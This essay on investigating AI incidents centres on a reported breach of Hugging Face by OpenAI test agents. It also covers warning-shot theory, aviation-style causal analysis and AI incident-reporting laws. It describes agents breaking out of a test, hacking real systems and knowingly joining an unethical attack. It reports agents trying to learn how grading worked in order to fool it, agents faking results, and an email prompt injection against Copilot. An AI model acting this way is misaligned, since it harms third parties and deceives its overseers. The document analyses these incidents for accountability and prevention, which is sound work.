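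OpenAI took five weeks, compared with six years for the advisers who revised their account of Chernobyl, and it published embarrassing facts about itself. It may have expected some of them to come out anyway. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.

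The technical report still explained the models' behaviour in a way that suited OpenAI. It attributed the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between them, none of which is a decision by a manager. "Rare" is also doubtful. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

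### Five candidates for the main cause

Security specialists tend to blame the breach on a badly designed test, which they see as a familiar kind of failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls its lessons "older than the headline" and says that only the speed and autonomy of the intruder were new. OpenAI's figures support part of this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the models discussed with one another. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that these could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

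One named cause was the models' behaviour. In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor, whose software had mislabelled the Minab strike, blamed a "malfunction" of the AI system. The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI invited them to examine the models' written reasoning. They found that the instructions had clearly limited what the agents should do. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined in anyway, while a few refused.

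The outside reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI's July statement said the models had wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better might be enough if the models only wanted those, but if they were trying to deceive whoever graded them, the problem would carry over to other tasks.

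One explanation is that the models did what their training had rewarded, in which case "malfunction" is the wrong word. On 8 August, before OpenAI's admission, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that training was the key to what went wrong (Willison (2026)). A critical review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, worries that OpenAI confuses suppressing the symptoms of misaligned behaviour with removing it. This explanation is the hardest to test, because nobody has trained the same model without the rewards for cheating and OpenAI has locked the model away. About 95% of the agents involved ran on that model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. But OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched, so this split is not good evidence that the main model's own training mattered.

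**Some coverage pointed to managers and staff who did not act.** Sabin's article led with the missed warnings, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* had a similar focus. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the breach. An alert had also gone off in June without stopping the test.

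Some commentary pointed to **the lack of outside rules**. OpenAI alone decided whether the test was safe to run and whether to stop it. The Next Web notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work. EU duties for advanced models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted a law requiring AI companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents and to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has.

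| If this is the main cause | The obvious remedy | What the remedy would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A badly designed test | Better isolation, and safeguards that stay on during tests | Models that behave the same way outside tests |
| The models' behaviour | More alignment research, or slower development | Companies that run risky tests without watching them |
| The training | Checks on what training rewards, and outside access to the records | Weak security around the finished model |
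| Managers and staff | Clear duties to report and stop, with liability for ignoring alerts | Behaviour that nobody notices |
| The lack of outside rules | Mandatory reporting and independent investigations | Anything that regulators do not know to ask about |

Several of these factors pass the counterfactual test. If ChatGPT's controls cut the risk by a factor of 100, their absence has an attributable share of about 99%. Stopping the test in June would probably have prevented this breach too, so the decision to continue could also have a share near 100%. OpenAI's hundredfold figure is a good reason to keep safeguards on during tests, but it doesn't show whether the training was sound.

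### What each investigator could see

| Investigator | What it could see | What it left out or could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike | Training records, test logs and its own staff | It is reviewing its handling of early warnings separately |
| Hugging Face | Records from its own servers | Which model was responsible, until OpenAI told it |
| Three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages and nine OpenAI researchers, over six days | The main model, its training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response |
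| State attorneys general | Whatever they can obtain by subpoena | They have not published findings |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony it can compel | Its focus is consumer protection |
| Private plaintiffs | Public reports, unless a court orders OpenAI to hand over records | Most of the internal evidence so far |

The outside review is the closest thing so far to an independent inquiry, and its terms of reference matter as much as those of the British inquiries did. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review to address, and OpenAI proposed the one about whether the nature of the test had contributed. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some information about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual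 property. The reviewers could therefore say a lot about the test and the models' behaviour, but very little about training or management, the two explanations that reflect worst on the company.

OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for these limits. The reviewers began while its own investigation was still under way, and OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data. They took no payment, said that OpenAI had made no unexplained redactions important to their conclusions, and praised its staff for being open with them. But they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so their report does not confirm most of what OpenAI said about its own conduct.

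The reviewers also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, to analyse it. They did not notice it lying, but could not rule out that it had. They warned that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better than they were. Investigators of other AI incidents will probably face the same problem, because no small team can read millions of words in a few days.

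The Decoder reports that METR has since said a proper investigation would need to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would let them test the training explanation.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Cunningham (2026), in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, reported that the agency had opened the investigation in the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, though people will probably remember it as a response to the breach. The breach may have made it more urgent.

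The FTC is also investigating METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Two of METR's staff helped write the only outside account of the breach.

In mid-October the FTC issued its demands for documents, as CBS News confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency planned to make executives testify. The FTC can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers, so it will probably compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. But a company's promises are only one part of why the breach happened. The consumer mandate also fits this breach poorly, because Hugging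 Face is not an ordinary consumer and no customer ever used the model that did most of the damage.

Other legal action uses similar theories. Walker reports that on 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over its safety measures, citing a press report about tens of thousands of potential security incidents that AI companies and researchers were examining. The next day a public interest law group sued over the breach, accusing OpenAI of an unfair business practice. OpenAI is an obvious defendant, as Tesla was at Key Largo. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports a gentler response from Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

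### Warning shots, kill switches and moats

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, meaning a harmful but limited event that could prompt governments to act before a worse one. The phrase helps OpenAI by turning attention from its own decisions in June to what everyone's models may do next. OpenAI added that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. But people with less to gain have used the phrase too, including one of the outside reviewers, who wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

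Supporters of "kill switch" laws can also point to the breach. California's legislature had already passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The breach is a weak argument for requiring a switch, because OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June and its staff saw no need to. It is a much better argument for rules about who must stop a test, and when. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for itself, and staff are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

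Walker quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's view that AI firms' warnings are meant to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat", meaning rules that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies do sometimes benefit from rules that only they can afford to follow, and they can exploit a real danger as well as an invented one. But it doesn't explain the breach itself well. Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its models were involved, and the breach has brought OpenAI subpoenas and a lawsuit.

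Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, and he co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies to report rogue behaviour immediately. But the administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, and Walker notes that its rules resemble what the companies were already doing.

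## Would a large AI disaster be recognised as one?

When OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, it assumed that a limited disaster can teach governments to prevent a worse one. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little until such an event happens, and a few openly hope for one. But a warning shot works only if people notice the harm, agree that AI caused it and choose a remedy that deals with AI. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how disasters change policy, mostly by looking at events such as oil spills, earthquakes and plane crashes.

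### Policy windows and focusing events

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Many problems compete for officials' attention, specialists spend years working out proposals, and politics shifts with elections, interest groups and the public mood. Major reform becomes possible when an urgent problem, a finished proposal and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so they favour people who already have a proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

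A focusing event, such as a disaster, can create an opportunity for policy change by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that affect a particular place or group and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

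Birkland originally expected large disasters to show people what had gone wrong and so narrow the debate. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, he calls that view incomplete at best. A large disaster becomes a symbol, and each group gives it the meaning that suits its goals. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, long before the 9/11 Commission existed, and conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress passed harsher penalties and money for school security, the kinds of measure it had the power to pass.

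People can also misjudge what a focusing event changed. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showing that the American nuclear power industry's prospects had collapsed by 1974, though many believe that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended its growth.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In 2026, AI governance researchers who favour halting the development of the most powerful AI listed eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely and come early enough for governments to act. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, so that people reconsider what they believe. People have to attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. It has to cause a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for more AI. A response has to be ready, with well-placed people to argue for it.

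The researchers thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response. The table largely follows their reasoning on pandemics and cyberattacks. It also applies the same conditions to job losses, which they left for later work. Most entries are forecasts based on little data.

| Condition | Pandemic made with AI help | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
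| Likely | Uncertain | Yes, since attacks without AI have already happened | Under way, to a disputed extent |
| Timely | Doubtful, because governments would be busy with the pandemic | Probably | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops | Only for the people affected |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes, unless people get used to a series of attacks | No |
| Unexpected | Yes | Partly, after years of warnings | No |
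| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably, alongside the attacker | Disputed |
| Backlash against AI | Doubtful, because AI would help develop vaccines | Doubtful, because defenders use AI too | Plausible |
| Response ready | Pandemic plans | Security rules and sanctions | Retraining and benefits |

The responses in the last row exist because the same harms happen without AI. Governments could adopt all of them without changing how anyone develops or releases a model.

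The researchers' pessimism depends partly on how they define success. They want limits on AI development, so they would call a pandemic a failed warning shot even if it led every country to stock up on vaccines and improve its hospitals. Someone who thinks better defences are the right answer to AI would call that response a success.

### A pandemic that nobody can trace

More than six years after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, investigators are still not certain where it came from. Most virologists think it passed from animals to people. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an NPR report, describes studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold live wild animals. Michael Worobey, one of the researchers, put the odds of a coincidence at 1 in 10,000. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and a laboratory in Wuhan studied bat coronaviruses.

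The World Health Organization set up a panel of 27 experts to study the origin of COVID-19. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of them wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had withheld records. According to WHO (2025), these included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale and information about safety at Wuhan's laboratories.

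By contrast, the CIA and FBI consider a research-related origin more likely, at low and moderate confidence respectively, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*, which also reports that the WHO panel dismissed such assessments as very speculative. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that, according to the head of the WHO, neither the WHO nor the panel had seen the agencies' reports or the data behind them. The panel and the agencies are therefore judging different evidence, as the investigators of Chernobyl were in 1986.

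To blame AI for a pandemic, investigators would have to show that people had made the pathogen, identify them, show that they had used AI, and show that they would have failed without it. If investigators had an even chance at each step, they would complete all four about 6% of the time. These odds are invented, and a confession or a seized computer could settle several steps at once. The AI company might have kept records of the conversations, but it would have strong reasons not to look for them.

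The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that these difficulties arise even when an attack is obviously deliberate and the evidence is in the investigators' own country. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, who died before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

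Governments do not need to know the cause of a pandemic to reduce the risk of another. Suppose someone puts the chance that a laboratory leak caused COVID-19 at only 10%. If the pandemic killed 15 million people, that is an expected 1.5 million deaths from poor laboratory safety, which would justify spending a lot to improve it. Yet *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, reports that research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. It suggests that the issue has become harder to deal with since the pandemic because it is now more political.

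### An attack with somebody else to blame

Investigators would have a better chance of tracing AI's part in a cyberattack, because AI agents work unusually fast and AI companies can sometimes see what the agents did. But tracing AI's part would not make it the dominant cause. Hart and Honoré observed that people stop tracing causes when they reach a deliberate act, and this applies to a hostile government's attack at least as well as to arson.

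The few cases so far fit this. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state hackers had used its model for 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages, but the biggest response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Policymakers hardly reacted. The Hugging Face breach did far less visible damage, yet it brought letters from members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general within two weeks.

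The essay's explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's incidents and stressed that they mattered, whereas lesser-known security firms described the Mexican breach. If so, whether the public recognises an AI disaster may depend on what the company with the most to lose from it chooses to disclose. Another explanation is that no human attacker was involved at Hugging Face, so only the models and their maker could be blamed. OpenAI is also an American company, so American officials can question it. There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most.

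How much an attack disrupts daily life probably also affects whether people see it as a disaster. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They damaged no equipment, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. If hackers working for a foreign state used AI to shut off a large city's water, people would certainly notice. The forecast that they would blame the state more than the software is plausible, but it is based on much smaller attacks.

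### Harms without a date

A slow harm never meets Birkland's definition, because it has no moment when everyone learns of it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, argues that even COVID-19 fits the definition badly, because the pandemic was global, experts had expected one, and officials knew about the virus before most of the public did. The paper proposes sorting crises by how quickly signs of trouble build up and how long the effects last.

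| | Effects last weeks or a few months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs build up quickly** | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters | COVID-19 |
| **Signs build up slowly** | Small Ebola outbreaks in the 1990s and 2000s | Avian influenza from 2003 |

Job losses from AI would resemble avian influenza in developing slowly, which could give governments time to prepare. Because bird flu spread slowly, American officials had time to revise their emergency arrangements and the liability rules for vaccines before a pandemic began. During COVID-19, by contrast, Congress passed 11 related laws between March and August 2020, almost all of which provided relief and none of which was designed to prevent another pandemic.

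Early action on slow harms depends on statistics that people trust, but economists still disagree about how much of the fall in young people's hiring is due to AI. DeLeo and colleagues observe that the public paid more attention to COVID-19 milestones, such as 100,000 deaths, than to daily counts. An unemployment rate of 10% might draw similar attention, but unemployment would be most likely to reach that level in a recession, and people would then blame the recession.

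### Which political story would absorb it?

People will probably fit an AI disaster into arguments they are already having, as they did with COVID-19. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page that replaced government sites about the disease, presents a laboratory origin as settled. Paul (2026), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*, combined a story about China with one about government failure by asking a Senate hearing why the institute that Anthony Fauci once led had paid for dangerous research in "a totalitarian country." Health Policy Watch reports that the American funding was about $600,000 over six years and that no investigation has substantiated a link to the pandemic. Fauci declined to answer the senators' questions, and in early August the committee's Republicans outvoted its Democrats to find him in contempt. The pandemic also became part of the argument about immigration,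 because the government used it as legal grounds to expel migrants at the border from March 2020 to May 2023.

| Event | Stories that could absorb it | Evidence for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic made with AI help | Rivalry with China, government failure, immigration | One pandemic, in which AI played no known part |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Rivalry with China, or corporate greed if the operator had neglected security | A few smaller attacks |
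| Job losses | Immigration and trade, or corporate greed | Surveys, mostly about older kinds of automation |

The forecast about jobs has the most data behind it, because Wu's survey analysis linked the risk of automation to opposition to immigration. The other two forecasts are closer to informed guesses and mostly about the United States. In Europe, a cyberattack that used an American model might become a story about dependence on American companies.

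Familiar explanations of a disaster can be true. China did withhold evidence about COVID-19, and a utility that ignored basic security would share the blame for a blackout. The problem is that these explanations sound complete without mentioning AI.

### Chernobyl and the case for optimism

Chernobyl is the best evidence that a visible accident can change policy quickly. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted two treaties through the IAEA. One requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the other covers emergency help.

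Several things made the international response to Chernobyl easier than a response to an AI disaster might be. Swedish workers detected the fallout two days after the explosion, and its radioactivity left little doubt about its source. The contamination crossed borders, so other governments had a direct interest. The IAEA already existed, employed the right experts and had the Soviet Union as a member. No body with comparable standing exists for AI. Even with the IAEA in place, its members agreed only on a voluntary action plan after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which received the same top severity rating.

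The two treaties also did not depend on knowing the cause. Governments adopted them a month after the Soviet delegation gave its misleading account in Vienna. That did not matter, because a duty to warn neighbouring countries is useful whether the operators or the control rods were at fault. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994. Governments might similarly agree to warn one another about AI incidents long before they agree on what causes them.

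Other optimists doubt that a catastrophe is necessary. They point out that concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and argue that politicians will take AI more seriously than nuclear accidents because it could kill them too. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments recognised very early as a danger to themselves. But the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament after 1945 and could not agree on terms, so recognising a danger may not be enough. It is also hard to tell how much of this year's concern arose without a warning shot, because the breach at Hugging Face happened while concern was growing. *If Anyone Builds It* describes "a collective shrug" in response to earlier signs, such as models that tried to escape in laboratory tests.

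### Blaming AI by mistake

Misattribution can also work against AI. The 2026 conditions require only that people believe AI was responsible, so an event in which AI played a small part could change the law if enough people blamed AI for it. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Iraq's government was largely unrelated to the September 2001 attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. In the same way, a small accident with a fairly weak model could lead to strict limits on much stronger ones if politicians who wanted those limits were ready.

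Campaigners who welcome that possibility would be taking a risk. A rule based on a mistaken cause may restrict the wrong thing, and opponents can attack it once better evidence appears. Rules can survive on doubtful evidence, though, as Glass-Steagall's separation of the banks did for 66 years. A false alarm could also make people slower to believe the next claim that AI caused a disaster. The claims about Minab may eventually provide a test of this effect, but nobody has measured it yet.

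## How could inquiries into AI harm avoid settling too early?

International rules keep aviation investigators' search for causes separate from the search for somebody to punish. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, first adopted these rules in 1951 in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation.

### Investigating without blame

According to SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the only objective of an aviation investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Police and courts can still act, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so separately from the investigation. An earlier edition of the annex, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), also has rules for keeping some records confidential so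 that witnesses will talk, and for reopening an investigation when important new evidence appears.

Air crash investigators usually publish a preliminary report after about 30 days and are supposed to publish a final one within a year, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), a Reuters story. The preliminary report normally gives facts without naming a cause, so the public has an official account before investigators have chosen an explanation. By contrast, OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach explained why the models had carried it out.

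Annex 13 doesn't forbid investigators from naming one main cause, and American investigators, who also follow it, are legally required to find a probable cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports contributing factors instead. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines these using a strict form of the counterfactual test. A factor contributes if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%.

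The last part of that definition lets investigators work backwards one link at a time. Suppose they are 75% sure that a pilot's error led to a crash, 75% sure that poor training led to the error, and 75% sure that a budget cut led to the poor training. Each link passes on its own, but if the three judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 42%, so a court that asked whether the budget cut caused the crash would probably say no. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* accepts that the connection weakens as the chain gets longer. It defends the approach by arguing that weaknesses far from the crash are often the ones worth fixing, and that findings that look less like a verdict are less likely to end up in legal battles.

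The ATSB also has a category called "other factor that increased risk". It covers factors that probably made no difference in the case being investigated, and factors whose role the evidence could not settle. An investigator can therefore publish a suspicion without either calling it a cause or dropping it.

Australia's aviation regulator has challenged this method. After an airliner crashed in Queensland in May 2005, killing 15 people, the regulator's lawyers told the inquest that the ATSB was biased towards organisational causes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The regulator was one of the organisations the ATSB had criticised. The coroner found no bias, but questioned the 66% threshold for judgements about human behaviour.

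A good method also needs enough evidence. In November 2009 an air ambulance jet ditched near Norfolk Island, and the ATSB's 2012 report concentrated on the crew. Canada's accident investigators reviewed that work in the *Independent Review of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau’s Investigation Methodologies and Processes* (2014). They thought the ATSB's methods were sound, but that its investigators had collected too little information about the operator and its oversight. The ATSB reopened the case and published a much longer report in 2017.

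### Why did each level of control fail?

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the best-known study of the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, argues that accidents should be explained as failures of control rather than as chains of events. Operators control the machine, managers control the operators' work, regulators set limits for managers, and each level depends on information from the one below. An accident means that these controls together failed to keep the system within safe limits, which can happen even if no part broke.

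At each level, the investigator asks what people were responsible for, what they did, what they believed at the time, and why their decisions seemed reasonable to them. In the Therac-25 case, an investigator looking for a broken part would find software errors, while one asking why nothing else stopped the beam would find that the manufacturer had removed the physical safety locks fitted to an older machine and had assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

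Leveson's method does not rank causes or say where to stop looking for them. Its reports can therefore be long, and critics can object, as they did about Grenfell Tower, that spreading blame so widely leaves nobody accountable.

### What an investigator of AI agents needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this tradition to AI systems that act on their own. They sort possible causes into system, contextual and cognitive factors, and say which records could reveal each kind.

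| Kind of factor | Examples | Records that would help show it |
|---|---|---|
| System: how the developer built the agent | Training data, what the training rewarded, standing instructions, the code around the model | Technical documentation, logs of changes between versions, access to the model |
| Contextual: the conditions it worked in | A vague task, a faulty tool, a web page with hidden instructions | Users' requests, the material the agent read, records from its tools |
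| Cognitive: where its handling of the task went wrong | Overlooking a warning, misreading it, choosing badly, carrying out a step incorrectly | The agent's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

"Cognitive" here describes visible mistakes and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person. These mistakes happen closest in time to the harm, but Ezell and his co-authors stress that they arise from the other two kinds of factor. An inquiry that stops at "the model made an error" has therefore found the trigger but not the factors that led to it.

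A small difference in cause can greatly change the remedy needed. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Copilot's written reasoning might show which happened, though models do not always write down what drives their answers.

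System factors can also combine, like the flood wall and the late warning. In April 2025 an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. OpenAI said afterwards that several training changes had each looked beneficial but might together have tipped the model toward flattery.

The categories mostly leave out questions about management, such as who approved the agent and who decided how closely to supervise it. The paper says its list is not exhaustive, but an investigator using it as a checklist would need to add Leveson's questions about the people in charge.

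### Conclusions depend on access

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) show how the same event can support different findings. In their invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product.

| Investigator | What it can examine | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model ("white box") | The model's internal parameters and its training data | Tampered training examples caused the behaviour, with high confidence |
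| The firm that used it ("grey box") | Logs, instructions, stored documents and records of actions | A corrupted document does not explain the behaviour by itself, with medium confidence |
| An outside regulator ("black box") | Outputs, and whatever the others hand over | The harm was systematic, but its source is unclear, with low confidence |

By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model, so the regulator cannot test the version that did the damage. The paper calls for a verifiable, dated record that ties each action to the exact model and settings behind it. It also notes that training data and model parameters, which last longest and often explain the most, usually stay with the developer, while the material that the firm and its clients could have captured may vanish within seconds.

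Access to evidence may also influence which cause an inquiry names, since an investigator who has only the logs will tend to find causes that appear in logs. Investigators can partly guard against this by stating how confident they are in each cause. Even full access does not guarantee proof, because methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate. Nobody has yet tested the paper's procedure on a range of real investigations.

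### A booking agent that cancels urgent appointments

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to fill its clinics. The agent cancels routine appointments that patients have not confirmed and offers the slots to other people. One Saturday it also cancels 30 urgent appointments, and two patients learn that they have cancer six weeks later than they should have. Investigators find five factors:

- On Friday a technician installed an update that left the urgency field blank in the records the agent reads.
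- The agent treated a blank field as "routine" and did not ask anyone.
- The vendor had trained the latest version of the agent to interrupt staff less often.
- The hospital no longer had a clerk approve cancellations.
- The agent's account allowed it to delete patients' referrals, though it deleted none.

They then apply the counterfactual test to each. When they run the vendor's previous version on Saturday's records, it stops and asks for help in 7 runs out of 10. The clerk used to catch about nine in ten wrong cancellations.

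| Without this factor | Urgent appointments cancelled (expected) | Attributable share | ATSB category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty update | 0 | 100% | Contributing factor |
| The agent's assumption about blank fields | 0 | 100% | Contributing factor |
| The vendor's change in training | 9 | 70% | Contributing factor, narrowly |
| The missing clerk | 3 | 90% | Contributing factor |
| The power to delete referrals | 30 | 0% | Other factor that increased risk |

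The shares add up to 360%, so investigators cannot use them to single out one cause. The finding about training also depends on the vendor's cooperation. If the vendor has deleted the previous version or refuses to let anyone run it, investigators cannot reach the 66% threshold and must instead classify training as a factor that increased the risk.

| | A report that looks for blame | A report on contributing factors |
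|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who made the mistake? | What should have prevented this, and why didn't it? |
| Main finding | The technician did not test the update | Four factors contributed and a fifth increased the risk |
| Evidence collected | Update records and an interview with the technician | Also the agent's logs, the previous version and the reasons for removing the clerk |
| Remedies | Discipline the technician and restore the field | Also make the agent hold incomplete records, have a clerk approve doubtful cancellations, test when new versions ask for help, and limit the agent's account |
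| The next time a field is blank | The agent cancels urgent appointments again | The agent stops and a clerk checks |

A report that blamed a malfunctioning AI would do little better, because the hospital might replace the agent and still have nobody checking cancellations. Leveson's questions would help investigators understand why removing the check looked sensible. Perhaps the clerk had approved 4,000 cancellations in a row without finding a mistake. It would also help to ask which expected events are missing, a question from ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020). Saturday's log might look normal until somebody notices that the agent, which usually asks staff a dozen questions a day, asked none.

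The hospital should restore the urgency field without waiting for the fuller report, which takes longer. A suitable place to do that longer work is the morbidity and mortality conference, where clinicians review cases that went wrong, without blaming individuals. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI that records the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the corrective action separately. Each action gets a named owner and a deadline, which is meant to make the process "blame-free but not accountability-free". If logs are missing or nobody knows which version was running, the reviewers record that as a weakness to fix. In a small trial, two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications of five illustrative cases, but both had co-written the paper, so the result shows little about how well reviewers at other hospitals would agree.

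### Do the new laws ask for causes?

Most AI incident laws now in force or due to take effect require companies to report that an incident happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what triggers a report under several of these laws.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Does the company have to explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
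| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No. It gives a short description and says why the incident qualifies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | It must investigate after reporting |
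| The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, including the chain of events and a "root cause analysis" |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These audits could find weak controls before an accident, but they would not explain why an accident happened.

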